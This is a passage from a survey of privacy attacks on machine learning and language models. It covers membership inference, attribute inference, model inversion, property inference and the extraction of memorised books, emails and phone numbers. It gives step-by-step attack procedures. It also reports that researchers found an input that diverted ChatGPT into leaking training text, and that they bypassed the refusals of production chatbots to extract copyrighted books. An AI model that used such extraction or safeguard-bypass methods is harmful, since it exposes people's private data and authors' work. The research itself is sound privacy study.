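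Verdicts on single texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and it varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The verdict could therefore flip depending on the order of the training data or the model under attack. Long passages and those seen late in training tended to be easier to identify.

LiRA was often wrong even about the passages it rated most likely to be members. In a pool where half the passages were members, 713 of its top 1,000 were members. If only one passage in 100 had been a member, about 2% of the passages above the same cut-off would have been members.

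Hayes and colleagues chose LiRA after comparing it with RMIA, but Tao and Shokri object that the comparison departed from RMIA's published method. They still agree that the two attacks perform about equally well with many reference models, so the dispute hardly affects the main result.

### Inserting documents by coin flip

Hayes and colleagues' models were small by current standards. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a document once affects a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to insert. They then re-ran a later 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents included. The Allen Institute's released model had trained on the same data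 in the same order without the insertions, so it was an almost ideal reference.

Among 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted at most once, insertion raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. Comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767, but a test with one threshold for all sources found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Standardising the token scores and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%, though Banaei and colleagues added these refinements after settling their original plan. An outsider would not have such a good reference model. Without one, every attack had a pooled AUC within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for guessing.

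Training on a subject can also raise the probability a model assigns to related texts that were never in the data. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted became more probable, probably because the model had trained on many similar papers. This increase was almost twice as large as the additional increase from inserting a paper. A publisher comparing two versions of a model could easily mistake this effect for proof that the newer one had trained on its articles.

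Repeating a paper in the training data improved the test far more than refining the score did. Once a paper had appeared between four and eight times, the test could find most members at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning removes many of these obstacles. The dataset is small, training may pass over it several times, and an attacker can often download the base model to use as a reference.

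In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 texts for three passes and compared its loss on every token with the base model's. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members, a gap of 0.062. The largest falls were on technical terms common throughout the dataset, which carried almost no information about membership. If the loss on one such term in a 100-token text falls by 8, the average fall rises by 0.08, enough to hide the gap.

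Their attack therefore counts how often the loss falls, and ignores by how much.

1. Slide a window of w tokens along the text and add up each model's losses inside it.
2. Calculate the share of windows in which the base model's total is higher than the fine-tuned model's.
3. Repeat for ten window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens and average the shares.

Across 11 datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the strongest earlier method. It found 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 5.2%. Larger models were much more exposed. On one dataset, the AUC was barely above 0.5 for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but 0.961 for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, where the attack found 57% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The attack was less accurate without the true base model as its reference. On Pythia-2.8B, the AUC fell from about 0.83 to 0.77 with a smaller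 Pythia model as the reference, and to 0.57 with no reference. Short texts were also harder, with an AUC of 0.61 at 64 tokens.

Tao and Shokri's InfoRMIA takes a different route. RMIA counts how many comparison records the tested record beats, so its score moves in steps. InfoRMIA measures the average margin instead:

score = log[p_target(x) / p_reference(x)] + average of log[p_reference(z) / p_target(z)]

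The average covers the comparison records z, weighted by their probability under the reference models. After one pass of fine-tuning on news articles, RMIA and InfoRMIA had almost the same AUC, 0.839 and 0.843. At a 1% false-positive rate, RMIA found no members and InfoRMIA found 23% of them. Four passes raised InfoRMIA's AUC to 0.945 but lowered the share of members it found to 16%. On a dataset of texts with made-up personal details, the AUC rose from 0.644 after one pass to 0.822 after four.

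A high score does not necessarily mean that the model has memorised anything private. InfoRMIA can also score individual tokens, and on the personal-details dataset the private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the rest. Some of the highest-scoring texts contained no private details.

An attacker may not need the model's probabilities. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned each text into four multiple-choice questions and classified the text as a member if the fine-tuned model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC over six models was 0.873. However, the rule is too loose to support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular text, because guessing among four options gets at least two answers right 26% of the time, and the model may have learned the answers from another source.

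### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive, not just one article. The uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of texts grows, so weak evidence from many texts can add up to strong evidence. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) combines several membership scores into one, then uses a t-test (a standard check for a difference between averages) to compare the suspect collection with texts known not to be in the training data.

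In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the suspect texts, at the 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order. It needed 87 when the reference was the publicly available model from before the final training stage, which is a more realistic choice for an outsider. These figures depend on having non-members that closely match the suspect texts. A newspaper's old and new articles would not match closely enough, which is the same problem WikiMIA has.

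Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, examine the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, instead of the model. A typical tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until its vocabulary is full. If one website uses an unusual word thousands of times, that word can become a token. Many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can check the token counts they are billed for.

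The best attack trains tokenizers with and without a website's pages, sets aside the tokens common to both groups, and checks which group's remaining tokens overlap more with the target's vocabulary. Tong and colleagues tested it on 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites, half of which they had used to train the target tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack had an AUC of 0.771 and found 35% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A blind classifier had an AUC of 0.513, so differences in wording do not explain the result. The attack worked better on larger vocabularies and larger websites.

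Tong and colleagues ran the test on tokenizers they had trained themselves, though these compressed text about as well as commercial ones. A positive result is also evidence about the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. It gives an investigator a good lead, but showing that the model was trained on the same data requires separate evidence.

### Poisoning the test itself

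Mangaokar and colleagues show that an attacker who can plant texts on the web can make a membership test give the wrong answer. The attack exploits the gap between the agreed definition of a member and the texts that affect the score. The attacker can frame an honest developer by planting passages that fall just outside the definition but lower the model's loss on the target text. The attacker can also hide a real member by replacing it with a version that still meets the definition but has little effect on that loss. Replacing a text is harder than adding one, except on sites that anyone can edit.

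They also prove that accuracy offers no protection:

advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ δ

A test's advantage is the difference between its average scores for members and non-members. δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a test that separates the groups by some margin on clean data must be wrong by at least that margin on poisoned data.

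The experiments, which used only fine-tuned models, followed this pattern. With membership defined by a shared run of seven tokens, the reference score was the best test on clean data (AUC 0.647) and the worst after poisoning (AUC 0.089), when it ranked most non-members above members. One replacement was enough to hide a member, while making a non-member look like a member took ten planted texts. Testing a whole collection did not help. Before poisoning, dataset inference gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) of 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members. After poisoning, it gave 0.999 for members and less than 0.001 for non-members.

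### Can a result serve as proof?

A 2024 position paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues states one side's view in its title, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The main difficulty is measuring the false-positive rate, which is how often a test would accuse an innocent developer. An expert witness would need models similar to the one in dispute but not trained on the text, and outsiders rarely have them. Mangaokar and colleagues also mention that a dishonest developer may be able to produce a certificate showing that the same model could have come from training without the text.

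The other side can reply that inconclusive evidence can still be useful. In *When language models remember too much* (2026), the German research centre RC Trust reports on a talk by the computer scientist Ivan Habernal. He said that membership inference can provide evidence that a model was trained on a book, but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about the original training data. A positive result could, for example, support a request to inspect the developer's records.

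The sceptics have the better case for a single text that a model was trained on once, since even Banaei and colleagues' almost ideal reference left most members undetected. Testing a collection is more promising if its owner prepares in advance. A publisher could write pairs of similar passages, publish one from each pair by coin flip, and keep the other secret. If a developer never used the published passages, the coin flips alone determine which of each pair has the higher score, so the publisher can calculate the false-positive rate without training any models. A court would probably want that rate to be lower than 5%. Scaled up, Banaei and colleagues' figures imply that a 0.1% rate would take roughly 30 pairs with an ideal reference, or about 200 with the earlier public model. The result would still not show whether the developer took the passages from the publisher's site or from someone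 else's copy.

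## Testing whether a hidden attribute can be recovered

Attribute inference fills in a missing field in a record, unlike a membership test, which starts from a complete one. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated this with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, and an overdose can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers therefore train models to predict a patient's dose from their genes, age, weight and other details. They often publish the model but keep the patient data private.

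Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear model of this kind on 2,644 patients. They then used it as an attacker would, to infer a patient's genes from the patient's actual dose and background.

1. List every combination of inputs that agrees with the known details.
2. Calculate the dose that the model predicts for each combination.
3. Weight each combination by how well its predicted dose fits the actual one, given the model's usual error, and by how common its values are in the population.
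4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and choose the variant with the largest total.

Suppose a patient takes 22 mg a week and the model's errors have a spread of 7 mg. A person can carry two, one or no copies of the common variant of the VKORC1 gene. The made-up figures below favour none.

| Copies | Predicted dose (mg) | Fit to actual dose | Share of population | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
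| 2 | 35 | 0.18 | 36% | 11% |
| 1 | 28 | 0.69 | 35% | 41% |
| 0 | 21 | 0.99 | 29% | 48% |

In the real study, the attack identified the VKORC1 variant for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For the other gene, CYP2C9, it was no more accurate than guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time. The attack was only about 3 percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from the link between gene and dose, which holds for patients in general.

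### Filling in the blank

The usual procedure for a classifier is simpler.

1. Make one copy of the record for each possible value of the hidden field.
2. Query the model with every copy and calculate its loss on the known correct answer.
3. Choose the value with the lowest loss.

An attacker who also knows how common each value is among similar people can choose the value t that maximises

P(t | known fields) × p(correct answer | known fields, t)

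Suppose a model gives a patient's actual outcome a probability of 0.90 if the record reads "smoker" and 0.80 if it reads "non-smoker". The losses are 0.11 and 0.22, so the simple rule of picking the lower loss gives "smoker". If only a quarter of similar patients smoke, multiplying each probability by the share of patients with that value gives scores of 0.23 and 0.60, and the answer changes to "non-smoker".

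*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of the attack that needs only the model's top answer and its confidence. If exactly one value of the hidden field makes the model answer correctly, the attacker chooses that value. If several do, the attacker chooses the one with the most confident answer, and if none do, the one with the least confident answer. A second version needs no confidence scores. The attacker collects the records for which exactly one value gives a correct answer, assumes those values are true, and trains a classifier on them to fill in the field for the remaining records.

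On data from a survey of 331 people, the confidence attack identified the right age group for 47%, compared with 28% for always guessing the largest group. The label-only attack was right for 96% of the 75 people for whom only one age group produced a correct answer from the model.

On a larger census dataset, the label-only attack correctly identified whether people were married 70% of the time, against 52% for always answering "single". But according to the counts that Mehnaz and colleagues published, it labelled 99% of people earning over $50,000 as married, and only 0.2% of those earning less. The rule "married if income is over $50,000" would also have been right for 70% of the same records. The attacks worked equally well on people outside the training data.

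### The imputation baseline

Survey statisticians have long used imputation to estimate a person's missing answer from their other answers and from complete records of similar people. An attribute inference attack makes the same kind of estimate using the model under test, so its results mean little without an imputation baseline, which is a guess made from general statistics without that model.

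Suppose an attack recovers a yes-or-no field correctly for 80% of 1,000 patients, and imputation is correct for 78%. Access to the model then accounts for only 20 of the attack's 800 correct answers. Imputation gets 220 patients wrong, so the attack's advantage over this baseline is 20/220, or about 0.09.

Even the attack's lead of 20 patients could be luck. If the two methods disagree on 100 patients, that lead means the attack is right on 60 of them and imputation on 40. Flipping a fair coin 100 times would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

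A second comparison, with similar patients who were not in the training data, shows whether the leak comes from the training patients' own records. If the same attack is right for 79% of the patients outside the training data, about one point of the gain comes from what the model learned about patients in general, and only one point comes from training on the patients in the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) applied both comparisons to earlier attacks in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* They built one dataset of 925,128 Texas hospital records and another of 1.7 million American census records, and trained a target model on 50,000 records from each. The hospital model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and the census model predicted whether a person earned over $90,000. For the baseline, they trained a separate neural network to predict the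 hidden field from the other fields. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospital | Ethnicity, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence and imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

Confidence alone beat imputation only for gender in the census. It did very badly on race because it doesn't account for how common each value is. Combining the two scored one to five points higher than imputation alone.

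Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people, as it does in membership tests. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also used each method to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the hospital model's training data, of whom 28% were Hispanic. They varied how many complete records the attacker had for learning general statistics.

They also introduced a white-box attack, which uses the activity of the network's neurons, the small calculations between its input and its output. The attacker takes records with known ethnicity, sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in all of them, and finds the ten neurons whose activity best distinguishes the records that were originally Hispanic from the rest. If these neurons are strongly active for a new record, the attacker infers that the person is probably Hispanic.

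| Correct among the top 100 | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Confidence and imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Neurons | 49 | 52 | 47 |
| Neurons and imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 |

Using the model's confidence alone, the attacker found 28, the same number as by choosing at random. Reading the neurons helped a lot when the attacker had few records, but hardly at all with 5,000. The census results were similar, except that imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50. A poorly trained baseline may therefore explain some of the apparent gain.

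The neurons seem to have revealed more about the population than about the patients in the training data. In an average run by Jayaraman and Evans, the white-box attack identified 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. When they removed these patients' records and retrained the model, 23 of the patients were still exposed. When they trained with differential privacy, 49 of the attack's top 100 patients from the training data were Hispanic, compared with 48 of its top 100 from outside it.

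Later work has adopted similar controls. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), which tests artificial datasets generated from real ones, compares each attack with a baseline learnt from separate data. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the target model with a second model that has the same design and settings but was trained on different data. If the target consistently recovers the hidden values better than the second model, memorisation is a likely reason.

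### Whether population patterns count as a leak

Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the argument that a model that only helps people guess from general patterns is doing science, not breaching anyone's privacy. A published study linking low warfarin doses to a gene variant lets readers guess that any patient on a low dose has the variant, even if that patient had no part in the study. On this view, if that were a privacy breach, much of medical research would count as one too, and patients could not prevent it by withholding their records. If the pattern is already public, releasing the model adds no risk.

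Graham Cormode, whom they also cite, takes the opposite view: a model that lets someone infer a person's private details more accurately is a privacy risk, whether or not that person was in the training data. A patient whose employer learns of a diagnosis suffers the same harm in both cases. The patterns are often not public either, and a model trained on confidential records may be an outsider's best source for them.

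Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, add that the usual baseline assumes an unrealistically well-informed attacker. On the census data, imputation identified marital status 74% of the time when the attacker's records closely matched the training data, but only 65% when they came from a different mix of people. The confidence attack, which needs no such records, was right 70% of the time. Access to a model can therefore help a badly informed attacker, but this result does not show that the model revealed anything specific to its training records. An attacker could also use published statistics to correct some mismatches.

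Some attackers don't need access to a model, so restricting access doesn't stop them. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) infers several private attributes of people in a network, such as a social network, by learning patterns from another network's data.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what decision is being made. A patient deciding whether to contribute a record needs to know how much better the attack works on people in the training data than on others, while a hospital deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model adds to the data a realistic attacker already has. Cormode's concern is a good reason for the hospital to hesitate, but McSherry's side is right that a successful guess is not by itself evidence of leaked training data.

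The distinction also affects the choice of defence. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, so it does not necessarily hide a pattern that thousands of records share. In the warfarin study, a strong privacy setting (an epsilon of 1 or less) prevented accurate guesses of the genes but made the dosing less reliable. In simulated clinical trials, models trained this way raised the risk of death or other serious harm compared with standard fixed starting doses.

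### Unequal risk between groups

An overall comparison with imputation can still miss groups for whom the attack works unusually well. Kabir and colleagues found that a field is easiest to recover in groups where it is closely tied to the model's prediction. If marriage and high income go together more often among men than women, switching "married" to "single" will change an income model's confidence more for men. An attacker can measure these changes without knowing anyone's marital status and target the groups where they are largest.

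To test this, Kabir and colleagues selected census records so that the link between marriage and income varied from state to state. The attacker's ranking of the states matched the ranking by the confidence attack's success, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). On an older census dataset that they had not adjusted, the confidence attack was right for 70% of people overall and 82% of those in the most exposed occupations, about a tenth of the dataset. Imputation with closely matching records also reached 82% when it targeted a tenth of the dataset, so the model gave no advantage over good general statistics.

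When the attacker also used type of work, race and sex to choose targets, the figures were 87% for the attack and 78% for imputation. The gap looks more like a real contribution from the model, but each method chose its own targets, so the two figures may describe different people.

Each group needs its own baseline. Mehnaz and colleagues reported that their label-only attack identified marital status for 86% of women and 62% of men, but an attack that usually predicts "single" will look most successful in whichever group has the highest share of single people.

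### Leakage through explanations

Many services explain their predictions, for example by listing how much each input contributed to a loan refusal. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations. Four of the studies reconstructed private inputs or attributes. In one of these, by Duddu and Boutet, explanations revealed race or sex better than predictions did. The attack worked even when the model did not use race or sex, because other inputs were correlated with them.

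Some explanations can reveal an input exactly. Shapley values, a common kind, divide a prediction among the inputs. For a linear model with independent inputs,

contribution = weight × (person's value − average value)

If a model adds 0.5 points of risk per year of age and the average age is 50, a patient whose report attributes 10 points to age is 70. An attacker can learn the weight and the average by querying the model with made-up patients, and then needs only a leaked or shared copy of the real patient's report to calculate their age.

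This exposes the data a person submits to the model, even if the model never trained on it. To measure the danger, Oksuz and colleagues recommend running the same attack with and without the explanation, because many studies also change the attack method. A chatbot's guess at a writer's age or city from their text also differs from attribute inference, because the clues come from that text and not from leaked training data.

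### Model inversion and property inference

Fredrikson and colleagues called their warfarin attack "model inversion", and some researchers still use the term for attribute inference. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses it only for reconstructing typical examples of what a model has learned. For instance, an attacker with a face-recognition model can start with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a particular person.

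The result may resemble the person without matching any photograph in the training data, which distinguishes inversion from extraction. How much it reveals depends on what the model's categories represent. A typical image of one named person can expose their face, but a typical X-ray of pneumonia may not resemble any one patient's. Mehnaz and colleagues note that accurate models tend to be more vulnerable to inversion because they have learned each category's features well.

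Property inference aims to learn a property of the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only black-box access and no tampering with the training data.

1. Assemble datasets with different proportions of women and train reference models on each.
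2. Query all the reference models with the same inputs.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the proportion from the outputs.
4. Query the target with those inputs and give its outputs to the classifier.

This method was 89% accurate against one image classifier. Liu and colleagues also used property inference to improve a form of attribute inference that uses a network's internal representation of an image. Knowing how common each attribute value was in the target's training data let them train the attack on a balanced set of examples, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 89%.

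Property inference also needs a baseline, since an outsider may be able to estimate a hospital's share of HIV patients from regional health statistics. Removing a few exposed patients from the training data would do little to hide that share, because the share would hardly change.

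## Testing whether a model repeats its training text

An attacker who infers a hidden diagnosis learns one field of a patient's record, but a model fine-tuned on clinical letters could reveal far more by reproducing part of a letter word for word. A tester can give the model the true opening of a letter and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers call text recovered this way discoverable. A tester can also query the model as an outsider would, without using any of the letters in the prompts, and check whether the output contains text from them. Text recovered this way is called extractable.

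The two tests can give very different results. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) notes that about 1% of the training text was discoverable in many language models, while the best-known outsider attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of its target's training data. Some real attackers fall between the two tests. For instance, they may have the first page of a letter and want the second.

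### Starting from the true opening

In the standard test, which Borkar and colleagues used on fine-tuned models, the tester gives the model a 50-token opening (about 38 words) from its training data and counts a success if the model writes the next 50 tokens exactly.

Most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This produces the same output every time, so one attempt per passage is enough. Most chatbots instead sample, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, and users can try again as often as they like.

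Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The first 36 tokens of the true ending were each the most likely next token, but the 37th was only the second most likely. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the text. Sampling would produce the whole ending 16.2% of the time.

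A tester who can see token probabilities doesn't need to draw any samples. The probability p of the whole ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the true text before it. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance of recovering the ending at least once in n attempts is

chance of recovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a single attempt will probably fail. But the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of recovering the passage at least once.

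On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the endings from Pythia 2.8B, but 9.04% were recoverable with enough samples. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test also ranked two other models in the wrong order. However, it can overstate the risk in ordinary use. Pythia 2.8B needed about 17 samples per email before 1.3% of the endings had an even chance of appearing.

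With so many attempts, a model might produce the right text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Of these, 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The gap is wide, although the unseen emails came from a spam collection and so did not closely match the training emails.

Attackers also don't know which output is right. They can check a card number elsewhere, but for other text they have to rank the candidates, for example by how often each one appears. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows a memorised piece of code for which 24 samples produced only six different strings, including the true ending. Agreement between samples is a weak guide in general, and it added almost nothing to a membership classifier that never queried the model.

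Requiring an exact match also undercounts leaks, since a leaked letter with one word changed is almost as harmful. There are too many possible near-copies to check one by one, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, keep the 20 or so most probable continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end within a few edits of the true text. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples and gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact ending had a probability of 14.3%, and including two near-copies raised the total to 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, allowing near-copies raised the share of passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

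### Searching without the opening

An outsider has to find memorised text among a great deal of ordinary output.

1. Generate many outputs from an empty prompt or from short scraps of unrelated web text.
2. Remove duplicates and rank the rest with a membership score, such as the loss.
3. Check the top candidates against the training data or, if that is secret, against the web.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used this procedure on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They first generated 200,000 outputs and examined those with the lowest loss. They found a software licence and a website's user guidelines, both probably repeated many times in the training data, but most of the false positives were the same phrase over and over. They then varied the openings, ranked the outputs in six ways, searched the web for the best candidates and confirmed the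 matches with OpenAI. According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, more than 600 of 1,800 candidates were word-for-word training text. One match gave a person's name, address and phone number, which appeared in only a few documents online.

Outsider attacks had been recovering much more training text than researchers could confirm by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the check for nine open models with public training data. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched the training data for any matching run of at least 50 tokens. They chose 50 by doubling 25, because they found no longer shared run in new news articles except direct quotations. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised 50-token runs.

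The total also depends on the number of queries. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text from the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, the number of different runs rose from about 590,000 to over 30 million. Pythia 1.4B seemed to leak more than GPT-J at first, but it began to repeat itself sooner and ended with a lower total.

Nasr and colleagues found an input that made ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, abandon its chat style and produce training text 150 times as often as before. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 examples, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web text. ChatGPT had at first seemed to reveal almost nothing because its chatbot training hid the memorised text without removing it, so a chatbot's low rate of repeating training text is not evidence that there is nothing to find.

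### Memorised books

Researchers can rarely obtain private letters, let alone publish their contents. Books are easier to study because the original text is available. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. Half were chosen at random, and the rest included popular books and books by authors suing Meta.

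For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model would produce the window's last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a 50-token ending as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. The table uses higher thresholds and gives the share of each book's characters that lie in at least one ending above the threshold.

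| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | Same book, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | Same book, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1% threshold, most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text covered, even with the two large Llama models. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several books almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, although the researchers had to supply the later chapter headings.

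Books published after the models were trained served as a control. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, none of their text came near the threshold. In one book, the most probable ending was 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

Besides repetition and model size, training and the length of the opening affect how much text a model repeats. Llama 3 models tended to memorise more of a given book than Llama 2 models of similar size, and Llama 2 more than Llama 1. Lengthening the opening from 50 tokens to 800 raised the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A test with short openings can therefore miss most of what an attacker with several pages could recover. The model still did not reproduce some passages at any opening length tested.

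### Books from production models

Commercial models are harder to test because they often refuse to recite books, filter their output and hide token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short passage from the start of each book, and any further text had to come from the model. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards.

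They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order, then divided their combined length by the length of the book. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of extended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
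| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures are not a ranking of the models, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model. They are also far above the typical result. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books and recovered at most 10% of the text in most experiments, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books. They recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained.

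Even GPT-4.1's 4% is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model refused to continue after that, but it may have memorised more than this procedure could extract. The researchers told the four developers about their findings in September 2025, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### False alarms

A match is good evidence of memorisation only if the model is unlikely to have produced the text in some other way. Even then, the model may have memorised the text from a source other than the one being tested. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on a copyrighted book. It reproduced four short passages of the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources.

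Predictable text also causes errors, because a model can guess it. Asked for an email address, a model will almost always write something that looks like one, and if the prompt contains a name, "firstname.lastname" at a popular provider is a good guess. Other "recovered" text is already in the prompt, or nearly so. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that models produced many phone numbers only because the prompt included a fax number or extension that differed by one or two digits. If a chatbot has web search, a tester should switch it off because, as Rijo points out, an article fetched during a chat looks the same in the answer as one from the model's weights.

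### Names, contact details and credentials

Results for books do not apply directly to private details, because a book is thousands of words long and may appear on the web many times, while a patient's phone number is short and may appear only once.

Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. An email address appeared in 300 of them and a phone number in the other 200. He gave each model the text just before the address or number, sampled 32 continuations, and checked them for an exact match. He then replaced that text with text from elsewhere and repeated the query. He excluded any match that the model also produced from the replacement text, since it might write that string in any context.

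Pythia 6.9B reproduced the email address or phone number for 83 documents (16.6%). It reproduced 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model tested, with 410 million weights, reproduced only 5.6% overall. Code and configuration files leaked about three times as often as prose (35.8% compared with 12.1%). A membership test based on the same kind of sampling did no better than a classifier given only the text, so good results on such a test would not have revealed the risk to these 83 documents.

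Luo and colleagues are much more sceptical. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights in 32 languages. When prompted with the true opening of the training text, the largest recovered only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. They also measured how much of each address or number already appeared as an unbroken run in the prompt. This overlap averaged 90% for recovered email addresses and 50% for the rest. When they kept only cases with less than 50% overlap, recovery fell almost to zero. With enough clues in the prompt, the models could also produce details that had never been in their training data.

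This is a serious objection to Maricato's figure. His control excludes addresses that the model would write anywhere, but not those it can guess from a name in the correct opening, so some of the 83 may be good guesses. But Luo and colleagues used greedy decoding, which undercounts, and their filter also removes addresses that are both guessable and memorised. The two studies also used different models and training data. A comparable model that never trained on the documents could help distinguish guesses from memorised addresses, much as an imputation baseline does for attribute inference, because any address it also produced would probably be a guess.

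Outsiders can recover some contact details without knowing how any training text begins. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 queries to GPT-J, none containing text from a real email, produced on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. When Luo and colleagues made generic requests in many languages, their largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers among many false ones. They consider this negligible because attackers would struggle to tell which were real and the outputs often included generic contact details. The risk might not be negligible if an attacker had a way to check them.

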